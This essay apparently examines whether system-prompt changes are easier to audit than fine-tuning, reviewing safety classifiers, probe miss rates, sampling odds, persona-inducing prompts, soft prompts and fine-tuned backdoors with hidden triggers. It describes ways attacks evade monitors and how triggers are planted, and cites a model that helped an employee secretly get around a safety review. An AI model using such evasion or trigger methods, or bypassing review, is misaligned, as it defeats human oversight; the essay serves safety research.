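Once an investigator finds the text responsible for a behavior change, removing it restores the model's original output distribution in new conversations. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after an unauthorized change to its system prompt. xAI rolled the change back (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025).

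A company that has kept the base model can also undo a fine-tune in one step. But reverting to it discards every other change the fine-tuning made, while deleting one instruction leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

A behavior can continue after the instruction that caused it is removed. If a customer's conversation is still open, the assistant's earlier recommendations remain in the prompt, where they can act as examples of the behavior.

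### Blocking a prompt before the reply

The largest AI companies now screen the live traffic to their models. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the input and another for the output. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews such systems, reports Anthropic's evaluation on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

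Reading the prompt separately from the reply proved to be a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who split a forbidden question into fragments, hid them among the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then uses it to judge the reply as the model writes. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The new classifier used 50% more computation.

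The version Anthropic built for regular use needs 3.5% of the computing power of the older design. A probe on the model's activations checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

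None of this gives a detection rate for real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful prompts got through. A low refusal rate can also affect many people. At ten million queries a day, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals, of which an unknown share would be mistakes. Understanding AI reported that the stricter filters on Claude Fable 5 switched a journalist to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?"

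Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed error rates for monitors that read only the prompt and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple probe, the improved probe the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify each prompt. All figures are percentages.

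| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

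The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short request for an attack has almost no effect on the score when the rest is a huge amount of harmless code. The improved probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score. It costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When Kramár and colleagues passed the roughly 8% of prompts with inconclusive probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google drew on their findings for the probes it now uses on Gemini.

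Some checks finish too late to block anything. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that judges content against a written policy, in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. The user may have the reply before the check finishes.

The Anthropic and Google filters screen for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They would not block the broadband company's sales instruction, because they weren't designed to detect hidden advertising. A regulator who wanted to block hidden advertising would need a different filter and a definition of what it should catch.

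### What repeated looks are worth

A prompted shift that lasts for many calls gives an overseer many chances to notice it. Suppose an auditor reads 1% of the broadband company's calls, chosen at random, and always recognizes the sales instruction. The chance of missing it on any one affected call is $1 - p$, with $p = 0.01$. Because the auditor chooses each call independently, the chance of missing it on all of $n$ calls is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding it at least once is

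$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

After 300 affected calls, the probability that the auditor has read at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. A check that reads very few calls can therefore be nearly certain to find a lasting change, but it may not find it soon. On average, the first affected call the auditor reads is the 100th, and by then 99 other customers have received the sales pitch.

The calculation changes if there are some instructions the auditor would not recognize however often they came up. If these make up a share $b$ of all harmful instructions, the formula becomes

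$$P_n = (1-b)\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

With a blind spot of $b = 0.3$, the chance after 300 calls falls to about 67%. It cannot exceed 70%, because reading more calls only helps with instructions the auditor can recognize.

Repeated checks by an automated filter are less likely to be independent than random samples are. The company sends the same system prompt on every call, and a filter that reads only that prompt will give it nearly the same score each time. If the filter misses it once, it will probably miss it all 300 times. An average detection rate may not show this. Suppose a filter always catches 1% of harmful prompts and never catches the other 99%. Its average detection rate is 1% per call, the same as the auditor's, but after 300 calls its chance of having caught a randomly chosen harmful prompt is still 1%, compared with the auditor's 95%.

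Most real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. If the detection probability $q$ varies from prompt to prompt, then

$$P_n = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right]$$

For $n \geq 2$ this is always lower than the value the simple formula gives for the same average, because $(1-q)^n$ is a convex function of $q$ (Jensen's inequality). Using a filter's average detection rate in the simple formula therefore overestimates its long-run performance.

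The simple probe in Google's tests missed 99.1% of the attacks in very long prompts. Sending one of those prompts again would have produced nearly the same activations, so the probe would have missed the attack again.

Two-stage systems can add blind spots, because the better classifier never receives the inputs that the first one doesn't flag. *Escalate or Close* (2026) found an example in screening ordinary web requests for attacks. A set of simple rules ranked the requests and passed the most suspicious 20% to a language model. In 80% of login-bypass attacks, the rules gave every request a score of zero, as they did for most harmless traffic. The combined system caught only 29% of all login-bypass attacks.

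Using different kinds of monitor helps more than running the same one repeatedly. If two monitors each have a blind spot of 30%, their shared blind spot is 9% if their misses are independent and 30% if they miss the same prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

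An exchange classifier also gets some new evidence on each call, because the customer's question and the model's reply change even when the system prompt does not. If a company keeps its logs, it can search them again with an improved filter, which can show how many customers a missed instruction reached.

### What a dated record of prompts reveals

A series of saved prompts can show when an instruction first appeared and what changed with it. *Arbiter* (2026) examined 49 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from five days in March 2026. Within one version, only the system prompt's section on the user's environment changed, such as the date and the current folder. The rules on behavior, safety and tools changed only when Anthropic released a new version. If the agent behaved differently in two sessions of the same version, an investigator could rule out a change in those rules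 as the cause and look at the user's files and messages.

Users can build a record like this themselves when the program runs on their own computers. Zechner (2025) wrote a tool that records every request Claude Code sends to Anthropic and built a website that compares the system prompts of any two versions.

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked or reconstructed, but 31 were official prompts from Anthropic's public, dated archive for its chat models. Between consecutive releases, the words Anthropic added and removed totaled an average of 1,319 for Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus models. These changes are large, since the five official prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined most closely averaged about 3,000 words.

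By contrast, a series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period changed by an average of about 15,000 words per step. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the size of these changes to the instability of leaked records and caution against treating it as evidence of what Anthropic changed.

The official archive also probably omits most of the text a model receives before the user's first message. For five Claude models, the researchers compared the published prompt with a leaked version. The leaked versions were on average 6.6 times as long and contained about 17,000 extra words, mostly about tools. Text about safety made up 34.5% of the published prompts but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. These shares are approximate, because the program that sorted the text classified only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly, and the leaks themselves may contain errors.

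Even a complete archive may not show what caused a change in behavior, because companies often change the prompt and the model together. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic updated the prompt when it released the new model in April 2026. A user who noticed different behavior that week could not have told from the archive whether the new prompt or the new weights caused it. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run both prompts on both models. Patsakis and colleagues did not run any models, so their study measures how much the text changed but not how the changes affected behavior.

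A prompt occasionally gives a clue about the weights. Willison (2026) quotes an instruction from OpenAI's Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are relevant. OpenAI presumably added it because the model had been bringing up these creatures unasked, a habit that more likely came from training than from any earlier instruction.

### Memory and retrieved documents

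Premise 1 also holds for stored text, which is in the input of every call it affects. Many assistants save notes about a user or a task, and some search a collection of documents before they answer. This material can influence behavior for months without anyone typing it again, but the model can use it only if the application puts it in the prompt. *Harness Engineering* describes a coding agent that inserts a fixed copy of its memory near the start of the prompt, and another, Aider, that inserts the contents of files and the earlier conversation. *Arbiter* found that a new section on memory made up a quarter of Claude Code's system prompt.

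A log of those calls may not show where the text came from. Suppose the broadband company's assistant reads a supplier's web page in March and saves a note that boosters solve most connection problems. In June the application adds the note to the prompt whenever a customer complains of slow internet. The June logs contain the note, and a deletion test would identify it as the cause of the sales pitch. But the note would look like company policy, and nothing in those logs would connect it to the supplier. An investigator would need the March logs, or a record of when the assistant saved each note and what it had been reading.

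Removing the note from a single prompt would not be enough either, because the application would insert it again on the next call. The company would have to delete it from the memory itself, along with any copies or summaries the assistant had made since.

Retrieved documents take longer to find because they enter only some prompts. The auditor needs 300 calls containing a misleading product sheet to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the sheet appears in 2% of calls, that takes 15,000 calls. The log also has to keep the document's text as the model read it. If it keeps only a web address, whoever controls the page can change the text before the auditor looks.

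## Recognizing what a visible prompt will do

The auditor in the broadband example had an easy task, because the instruction to recommend a booster was in plain English and the assistant followed it. Premise 2 holds only if a reader can work out the effects of other prompts from their text too, which requires predicting how a prompt's parts will combine and how a particular model will respond to them.

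### Ten harmless facts and three filters

Prompts made of biographical facts can lead a model to answer as the person they describe, so they are a good test of whether a prompt's effect can be recognized by reading it. For example, a prompt might contain ten facts about a dictator's childhood, diet and favorite music, without his name or his politics. A sentence filter scores each sentence separately and flags the prompt if any score is above a threshold. A whole-prompt filter scores all the text together. An output monitor scores the model's reply.

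*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* explains the persona effect with a framework from Bigelow and colleagues, in which each fact adds to the evidence about who is speaking. In a simplified version, the model's side of the conversation belongs either to the dictator ($D$) or to an ordinary assistant ($A$). If the facts $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ are independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply:

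$$\frac{P(D \mid f_1, \ldots, f_k)}{P(A \mid f_1, \ldots, f_k)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(f_i \mid D)}{P(f_i \mid A)}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4,000 and each fact multiplies them by four. These numbers are invented, but they put the halfway point at six facts, where it was for Llama 3.3 70B. The table assumes that the two input filters calculate exactly how likely the text they score is to bring out the dictator, and that the output monitor detects every harmful reply. It also assumes that the model, once in character, gives harmful replies 80% of the time, the highest rate Kim and colleagues report for harmful personas on unrelated questions.

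| Facts in the prompt | Sentence filter's highest score | Whole-prompt filter's score | Chance that a reply is harmful and the output monitor catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 51% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 80% |

With a threshold of 1%, the whole-prompt filter would flag this prompt at the third fact. The sentence filter cannot catch the prompt, however many facts it contains, unless the filter's threshold is so low that it flags every remark about someone's birthplace.

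A real whole-prompt filter would have to recognize the dictator from the facts and also predict that the model would impersonate him, since a history teacher's quiz might contain the same ten facts. The content filters in Kim and colleagues' tests evidently made these inferences very rarely. Flagging every set of biographical facts would also flag harmless personas, which models adopted just as readily in the same experiments, with almost no harmful answers.

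Output monitoring doesn't require predicting what a prompt will do, but what it catches depends on what users ask. If a user asks the dictator how to boil an egg, the reply will probably be harmless and the monitor will be right to pass it. Someone deciding whether to approve the prompt for general use would learn very little from that reply.

Sometimes a prompt contains something alarming, but the harm appears in answers on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples on a narrow subject, and the models then gave misaligned answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier prompting experiments of this kind used examples of the bad behavior itself. Someone reading such a prompt would expect more bad answers on the same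 subject, but might not expect them on others.

Some inputs are also written to evade filters, so a filter's performance on ordinary traffic does not reliably predict how well it will catch them.

### A trigger made of examples

Berczi and his coauthors also built prompts whose effect depended on formatting markers in the question. They mixed equal numbers of facts about Hitler and answers from an ordinary assistant, such as that it has no birthplace because it is an AI. They put markers around each Hitler fact but not around the assistant's answers. The model identified as Hitler almost every time when the test question also had the markers, and stayed closer to its usual behavior when it didn't.

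As a control, the researchers put the markers around the assistant's answers instead and left the Hitler facts unmarked. The result reversed, with the model answering marked questions as the normal assistant and unmarked questions in the Hitler persona. The model had therefore learned a rule from how the examples were arranged, and the markers did not suggest Hitler on their own.

The prompt never states that rule, but it contains everything needed to work it out, which is not true of a fine-tuned backdoor. A patient reader might notice that the marks line up exactly with one kind of example, though someone who saw only the final question would see only some odd formatting. The conditional persona was also fairly weak. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for how deeply models adopt personas, found that 48 examples in the prompt produced a weaker version than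 fine-tuning did.

The same assistant answers can have opposite effects on a model that already has a hidden rule in its weights, depending on whether they include the rule's markers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when a question had the markers, which it then did 60% of the time. Adding assistant answers to the prompt cut this to zero when the answers were marked but raised it to 72% when they were unmarked, although a reader would expect repeated statements of "I am an AI" to weaken the persona. The fall to zero is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise may be partly chance. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in the team's other tests, a difference of 12 points is only suggestive.

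### The same text in another model or another place

Even without a hidden rule, a reader has to know the model as well as the text to predict what a prompt will do. Sturgeon and colleagues put 32 facts about each of 15 historical figures into prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, and the model adopted the figure's identity 50.4% of the time on average. The rate was 80–100% for the more famous figures and zero for some obscure ones, so prompts with the same form can have very different effects on the model's identity.

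The same direct instruction can also affect some models more than others. Given a two-sentence system prompt to be Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, GPT-4.1 scored 0.95 out of 1 for identifying as him, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.43. Berczi and colleagues report that Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright and mostly kept answering as an assistant. They suggest that Anthropic's training suppresses personas of this kind, but they did not test this explanation.

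The position of examples in a prompt can also change a model's answers. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same block of five worked examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message, and tested ten open models on eight tasks. When a small Qwen model sorted news stories by topic, moving the examples changed up to 45.5% of its answers.

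Larger models' answers generally changed less when the examples in a prompt were moved. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's answers and more than 20% of the 3B version's. But which position worked better depended on the model, so a reader could not have relied on a general rule. On grade-school math, moving the examples from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message cut the 3B model's share of improved answers from 42% to 11% but raised the 70B model's share from 21.5% to 88%.

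The study's highest rates of change, close to 100% on summaries, may include many harmless differences. Cobbina and Zhou counted a free-form answer as changed if its score for similarity to a reference text moved by more than 0.05, and two acceptable summaries could easily differ by that much.

A better-known study of position is harder to interpret. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models from 2024 to describe 50 demographic groups to users from each of those groups. Either the system prompt or the user's message stated which group the user belonged to. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all audiences, then averaged the gaps. Putting the information in the system prompt rather than the user's message raised the average gap by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197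 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but made practically no difference for GPT-4o-mini.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of propping up an unequal economy when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did. However, only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could account for much of the gap. Cobbina and Zhou's experiment is better evidence about the effect of position because they moved a block of the prompt without changing it.

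Models also fail to follow system prompts, particularly in long conversations and with complex instructions, according to a series of studies cited in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). The paper adds that terms such as "fair" and "neutral" mean different things to different people, and concludes that someone has to test what a prompt does as well as check its vocabulary. Its record of changes to Grok's prompt suggests that developers also have difficulty predicting a prompt's effects from its wording. On July 9, 2025, xAI deleted a line telling the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a line permitting much the same thing. The company was presumably looking for an acceptable wording by trial and error.

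### How well people and tools predict the effect

People seem to be poor at predicting what their own prompts will do. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked volunteers to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and estimate how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy and flattery. The volunteers misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze.

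The "correct" answers in that study came from the model's activations, not from the chatbot's replies. Karny and colleagues recorded a small Llama model's activations while it answered under pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be warm or to be detached. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction for each trait, and they scored a volunteer's prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. This measure may be imperfect, so volunteers who disagreed with it were not necessarily wrong. The volunteers were also ordinary users, and professional auditors might do better.

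In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases of unexpected model behavior and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. In another, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "hooked on being accepted". When they changed this to "love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In the most worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. They traced this to a line in the system prompt asking the model to be "direct, honest, and bold", an instruction many companies would willingly use.

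Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and their method searches for surprising cases, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often people misjudge what an ordinary prompt will do. But they are evidence that the words that determine a model's behavior can look harmless.

The same researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's activations would help with prediction. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviors deliberately fine-tuned into a model, which complicates the argument that prompts are easier to understand than fine-tuning.

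Predicting a broad category of behavior may be easier than predicting the effect of an edit. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses a model's activations while it reads a prompt to forecast its activations while it answers. Classifiers trained on real answers still detected some signs of self-harm content and deception in the forecasts. Such a filter could give a warning before the reply begins, but only about categories that already have a trained classifier.

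### Prompts without words

Models tend to behave consistently with whatever behavior their context displays. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) starts from this tendency and reports that even yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions can influence what a model does later. Someone could understand every word of those answers and still be unable to predict their effect.

Soft prompts take this to the limit. Before a model processes text, it looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A developer who runs the model on their own computers can skip the table and insert vectors directly. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors, $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, that the developer has found by training:

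$$\max_{v_1, \ldots, v_m} \sum_{(x, y)} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid v_1, \ldots, v_m, E(x)\big)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of vectors for the user's query, and the sum runs over a set of example queries and the answers the developer wants. Training adjusts only the vectors and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed. Fine-tuning can use the same examples and objective, but adjusts $\theta$ instead.

The broadband company could use its rewritten support chats in this way. With 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, its sales policy would consist of 81,920 numbers placed in front of every customer's message. This would be a prompted shift, since the weights would not change and the behavior would stop when the company removed the vectors. An auditor with access to the vectors could save them, see which day they changed and test the assistant without them, but could not read them. The vectors do not have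 to match any entry in the table, and the words closest to them need not describe what they do, although some researchers try to turn soft prompts into words to audit training data.

Soft prompts therefore satisfy premise 1 but completely fail premise 2. Customers of a service that accepts only text cannot send vectors, so the problem arises mainly with providers themselves and people who run open models. In those cases, a log that stores only text would omit the soft prompt, and the record of the call would look as unremarkable as the log of a fine-tuned model.

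### Testing a prompt by running it

Defenders of the argument from visibility can reasonably reply that an overseer who finds a suspicious prompt can give it to the model and look at the answers, so she does not have to predict its effect.

Finding out what a visible prompt will do is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues have an investigating model make 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and collect new replies after each one. A full investigation costs roughly $1–2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. They note that predicting the result of an edit has little value when one can simply run the edited prompt.

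Running a prompt can also show that it is less harmful than it looks. One odd, self-referential text that might alarm a reader makes GPT-4o take on a persona known as Spiral. In Berczi and colleagues' tests, the model adopted the persona thoroughly but refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on one test of its values.

An overseer can also run a fine-tuned model, but she would have less idea of what to ask. Suppose a prompt contains marked and unmarked examples like those in the Hitler experiment. She can see the mark, so she tries a question 30 times with it and 30 times without it, or 60 runs in total. If the same rule is in the weights and she can only send inputs and read outputs, she has to guess the mark. Testing 10,000 candidates 30 times each could take 300,000 runs, and the right mark might not be among the candidates.

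Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend if it is weakened to the claim that someone who has the prompt can find out, with little effort, how it affects the answers to questions she thinks to ask. Even this weaker claim is of limited help with soft prompts, because she can compare the answers with and without the vectors but can't tell from the vectors which questions to try.

How similar two prompts seem can depend heavily on the questions a tester asks. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Voldemort both when its prompt contained biographical examples and when a system prompt told it to be him, so a tester who asked only for its name would have rated the two prompts about equal. But when Berczi and colleagues asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model refused with the biographical examples and gave advice with the system prompt.

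Small changes in wording can also change the result. In the same study, the score for Voldemort defending claims that did not fit his world fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones. Most configurations had only eight samples per question, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap that size could decide whether a prompt passes.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal how a prompt changes a model's behavior. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes prompts that changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict. A company that compared only accuracy scores could miss this change.

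A short test is likely to miss rare behavior. If a prompt causes one harmful reply in 1,000, a test with 30 replies has a 3% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 replies to raise the chance to 95%. A test of that size is still practical for one system prompt, but the overseer would have to repeat it whenever the provider updated the model, because the same text might affect the new weights differently.

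The hardest part of a prompt to test in advance is the text that a long conversation will add to it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) notes that researchers usually evaluate personas in short exchanges, often a single question and answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the biographical facts appeared as ordinary turns of dialogue, so a company could test its system prompt thoroughly and still miss an effect that begins with the sixth fact a user mentions. An output monitor on live calls might catch the effect, but it would be just as likely to catch the same reply from a fine-tuned model.

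## Staying hidden in the weights

Premise 3 is that no comparable check finds a behavior change made by fine-tuning. Output monitors seem to be a counterexample, since they check replies the same way whether a prompt or fine-tuning produced them. Whether they work depends on which of three properties the change has, and people who call fine-tuning hidden often don't distinguish the three.

### Absent, persistent or silent

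A behavior change made by fine-tuning does not appear in the input, so an input filter cannot detect it. However, the replies of the broadband company's fine-tuned assistant are as easy to read as any other assistant's.

The shift also *persists across calls*. This makes it more harmful, because it can reach every customer until the company replaces the model. But it also helps testers, because their findings still hold as long as the weights stay the same, whereas a company could change the system prompt as soon as testing ended.

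Finally, a shift may be *silent on most inputs*, appearing only when a trigger is present. Of the ways a shift can stay hidden, only this one makes output testing fail. If a share $t$ of test inputs contain the trigger, and the behavior appears in a share $r$ of the replies to those inputs, the auditor's formula for repeated checks applies to random test inputs with $p = tr$.

An assistant that recommends the booster in 60% of its replies to every kind of complaint has $t = 1$, and a tester who sends five complaints has a 99% chance of seeing the recommendation. If the assistant does this only when customers mention living alone, which happens in one complaint in 1,000, the tester needs about 5,000 complaints for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a string that no customer would type, $t$ is zero and random testing never finds it.

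A prompt can also set a rule without stating it, as when marked and unmarked examples switched the Hitler persona on and off, but a tester can at least search the prompt's text for likely triggers.

### A trigger missing from the training data

An attacker creating an ordinary backdoor includes both the trigger and the behavior in the training data. For example, the data might show an assistant acting maliciously in 2027 but not in other years, which a careful reader could notice. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues created backdoors using data that contain neither the trigger nor the behavior.

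In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the goals of the good Terminator from the film sequels. The same actor plays a killer Terminator in the first film, which takes place in 1984. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on. The year 1984 did not appear in the dataset, so the model presumably made the connection from what it already knew about the films.

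Another experiment represented each US president by a string of digits with his number hidden at a fixed position. For example, "57201609" stood for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. After training on some of the presidents, the model could sometimes act as others whose strings it had never seen. Some training runs failed, but in the successful ones, accuracy on the unseen presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, showed no matching change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the jump.

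These experiments, most of them on one model, show that such triggers are possible. Betley and colleagues did not study how an attacker would get the data into a real training process, or whether existing defenses would detect the backdoors. They also have no general theory of which datasets produce such effects, so a developer could not use their work to rule out a trigger in advance.

### What a log explains when the weights are in doubt

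The trigger for the Terminator backdoor is visible in the prompt, which gives the year. But a reader who doesn't know how the weights respond to that year has no reason to suspect it, since many system prompts include a date. A filter that blocked every mention of 1984 would also block harmless requests, such as questions about history homework.

A deletion test on this call would give a correct but misleading result. Removing the year would remove the hostile goals, so the investigator would identify the year as the cause. She might then delete it from the system prompt and consider the problem solved. But the rule would still be in the weights, and the next user to mention 1984 would trigger it again. To find out whether the prompt alone explains the behavior, she would also have to run the prompt on the base model.

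This limits what follows from premise 1. The log will contain whatever prompt change triggered the behavior, but investigators cannot tell from the log alone whether an ordinary model would have reacted the same way. To explain the behavior from the log, they need some other reason to trust the weights.

### Triggers that developers create by accident

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmful training examples with ordinary ones, training the model on ordinary examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the harmful behavior seems acceptable. All three made the models look safe on standard tests but could leave misalignment that returned when a test question resembled the training data.

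In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. Next they used a system prompt to tell the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, which is somewhat like a coding task. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt.

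The table compares several of their models with and without a cue from the training data. The last two columns give the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
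| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Preparing materials for a class | near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of "a road trip" (one question) | 0 | 8.7 |

The results vary a good deal in strength. The 0.41% in the third row is only about ten answers in 2,400, so training on ordinary chats afterwards removed nearly all of the misalignment. GPT-4o also showed almost no effect from the teaching cue (0.3%). Mixing the data was the least effective of these methods, and it happens by default when a few bad examples get into a large dataset.

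Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful examples teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when a prompt shares features with those examples. Training on ordinary chats counteracts the general tendency but has less effect on the second, because ordinary chats rarely contain those features. When the features are present, the misbehavior can extend beyond the subject of the harmful examples. For instance, a model trained on insecure code might endorse extreme views in a Python string.

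Inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, produced the least predictable triggers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler in a distinctive format, mixed with ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then used that format to ask the model its name. Without the instruction, nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never answered as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to almost 100%.

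The persona also returned in some of the models when they were given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which an operator might well add as a safeguard.

The researchers also inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code by training it under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The resulting models gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt only described a truthful assistant. They did so especially often when the prompt told them not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post. This wording closely follows two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. The same prompt did not make the original GPT-4.1 misaligned. xAI therefore could not determine from its deletion tests how much the lines contributed and how much the training did, though this result is not evidence that anything was wrong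 with Grok's weights.

All of these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on fixed examples, which Dubiński and colleagues call a toy setting. The effect shrank when they moved closer to the way large companies train models. In one test, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a realistic training process in which safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

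A developer who knows which training examples were harmful can include similar cues in the tests. Dubiński and colleagues think someone without this knowledge is unlikely to guess the cues, and that trying every possible one may not be practical.

### Behavior after the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of input–output testing can certify how a model will behave after one more training step. Even testing every possible input would show only how the model behaves with its current weights.

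They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with working instructions. A model is aligned if it never produces a forbidden output. A training step on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; \mathcal{V})$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The model is robustly aligned for $\mathcal{V}$ if it stays aligned after this step, whatever the step size. According to the theorem, which assumes some mild technical conditions, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned, and nobody can tell the difference from its outputs. This holds for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, including harmless training data that have nothing to do with the forbidden behavior.

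The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ is a model with two weights. Model A has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and model B has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

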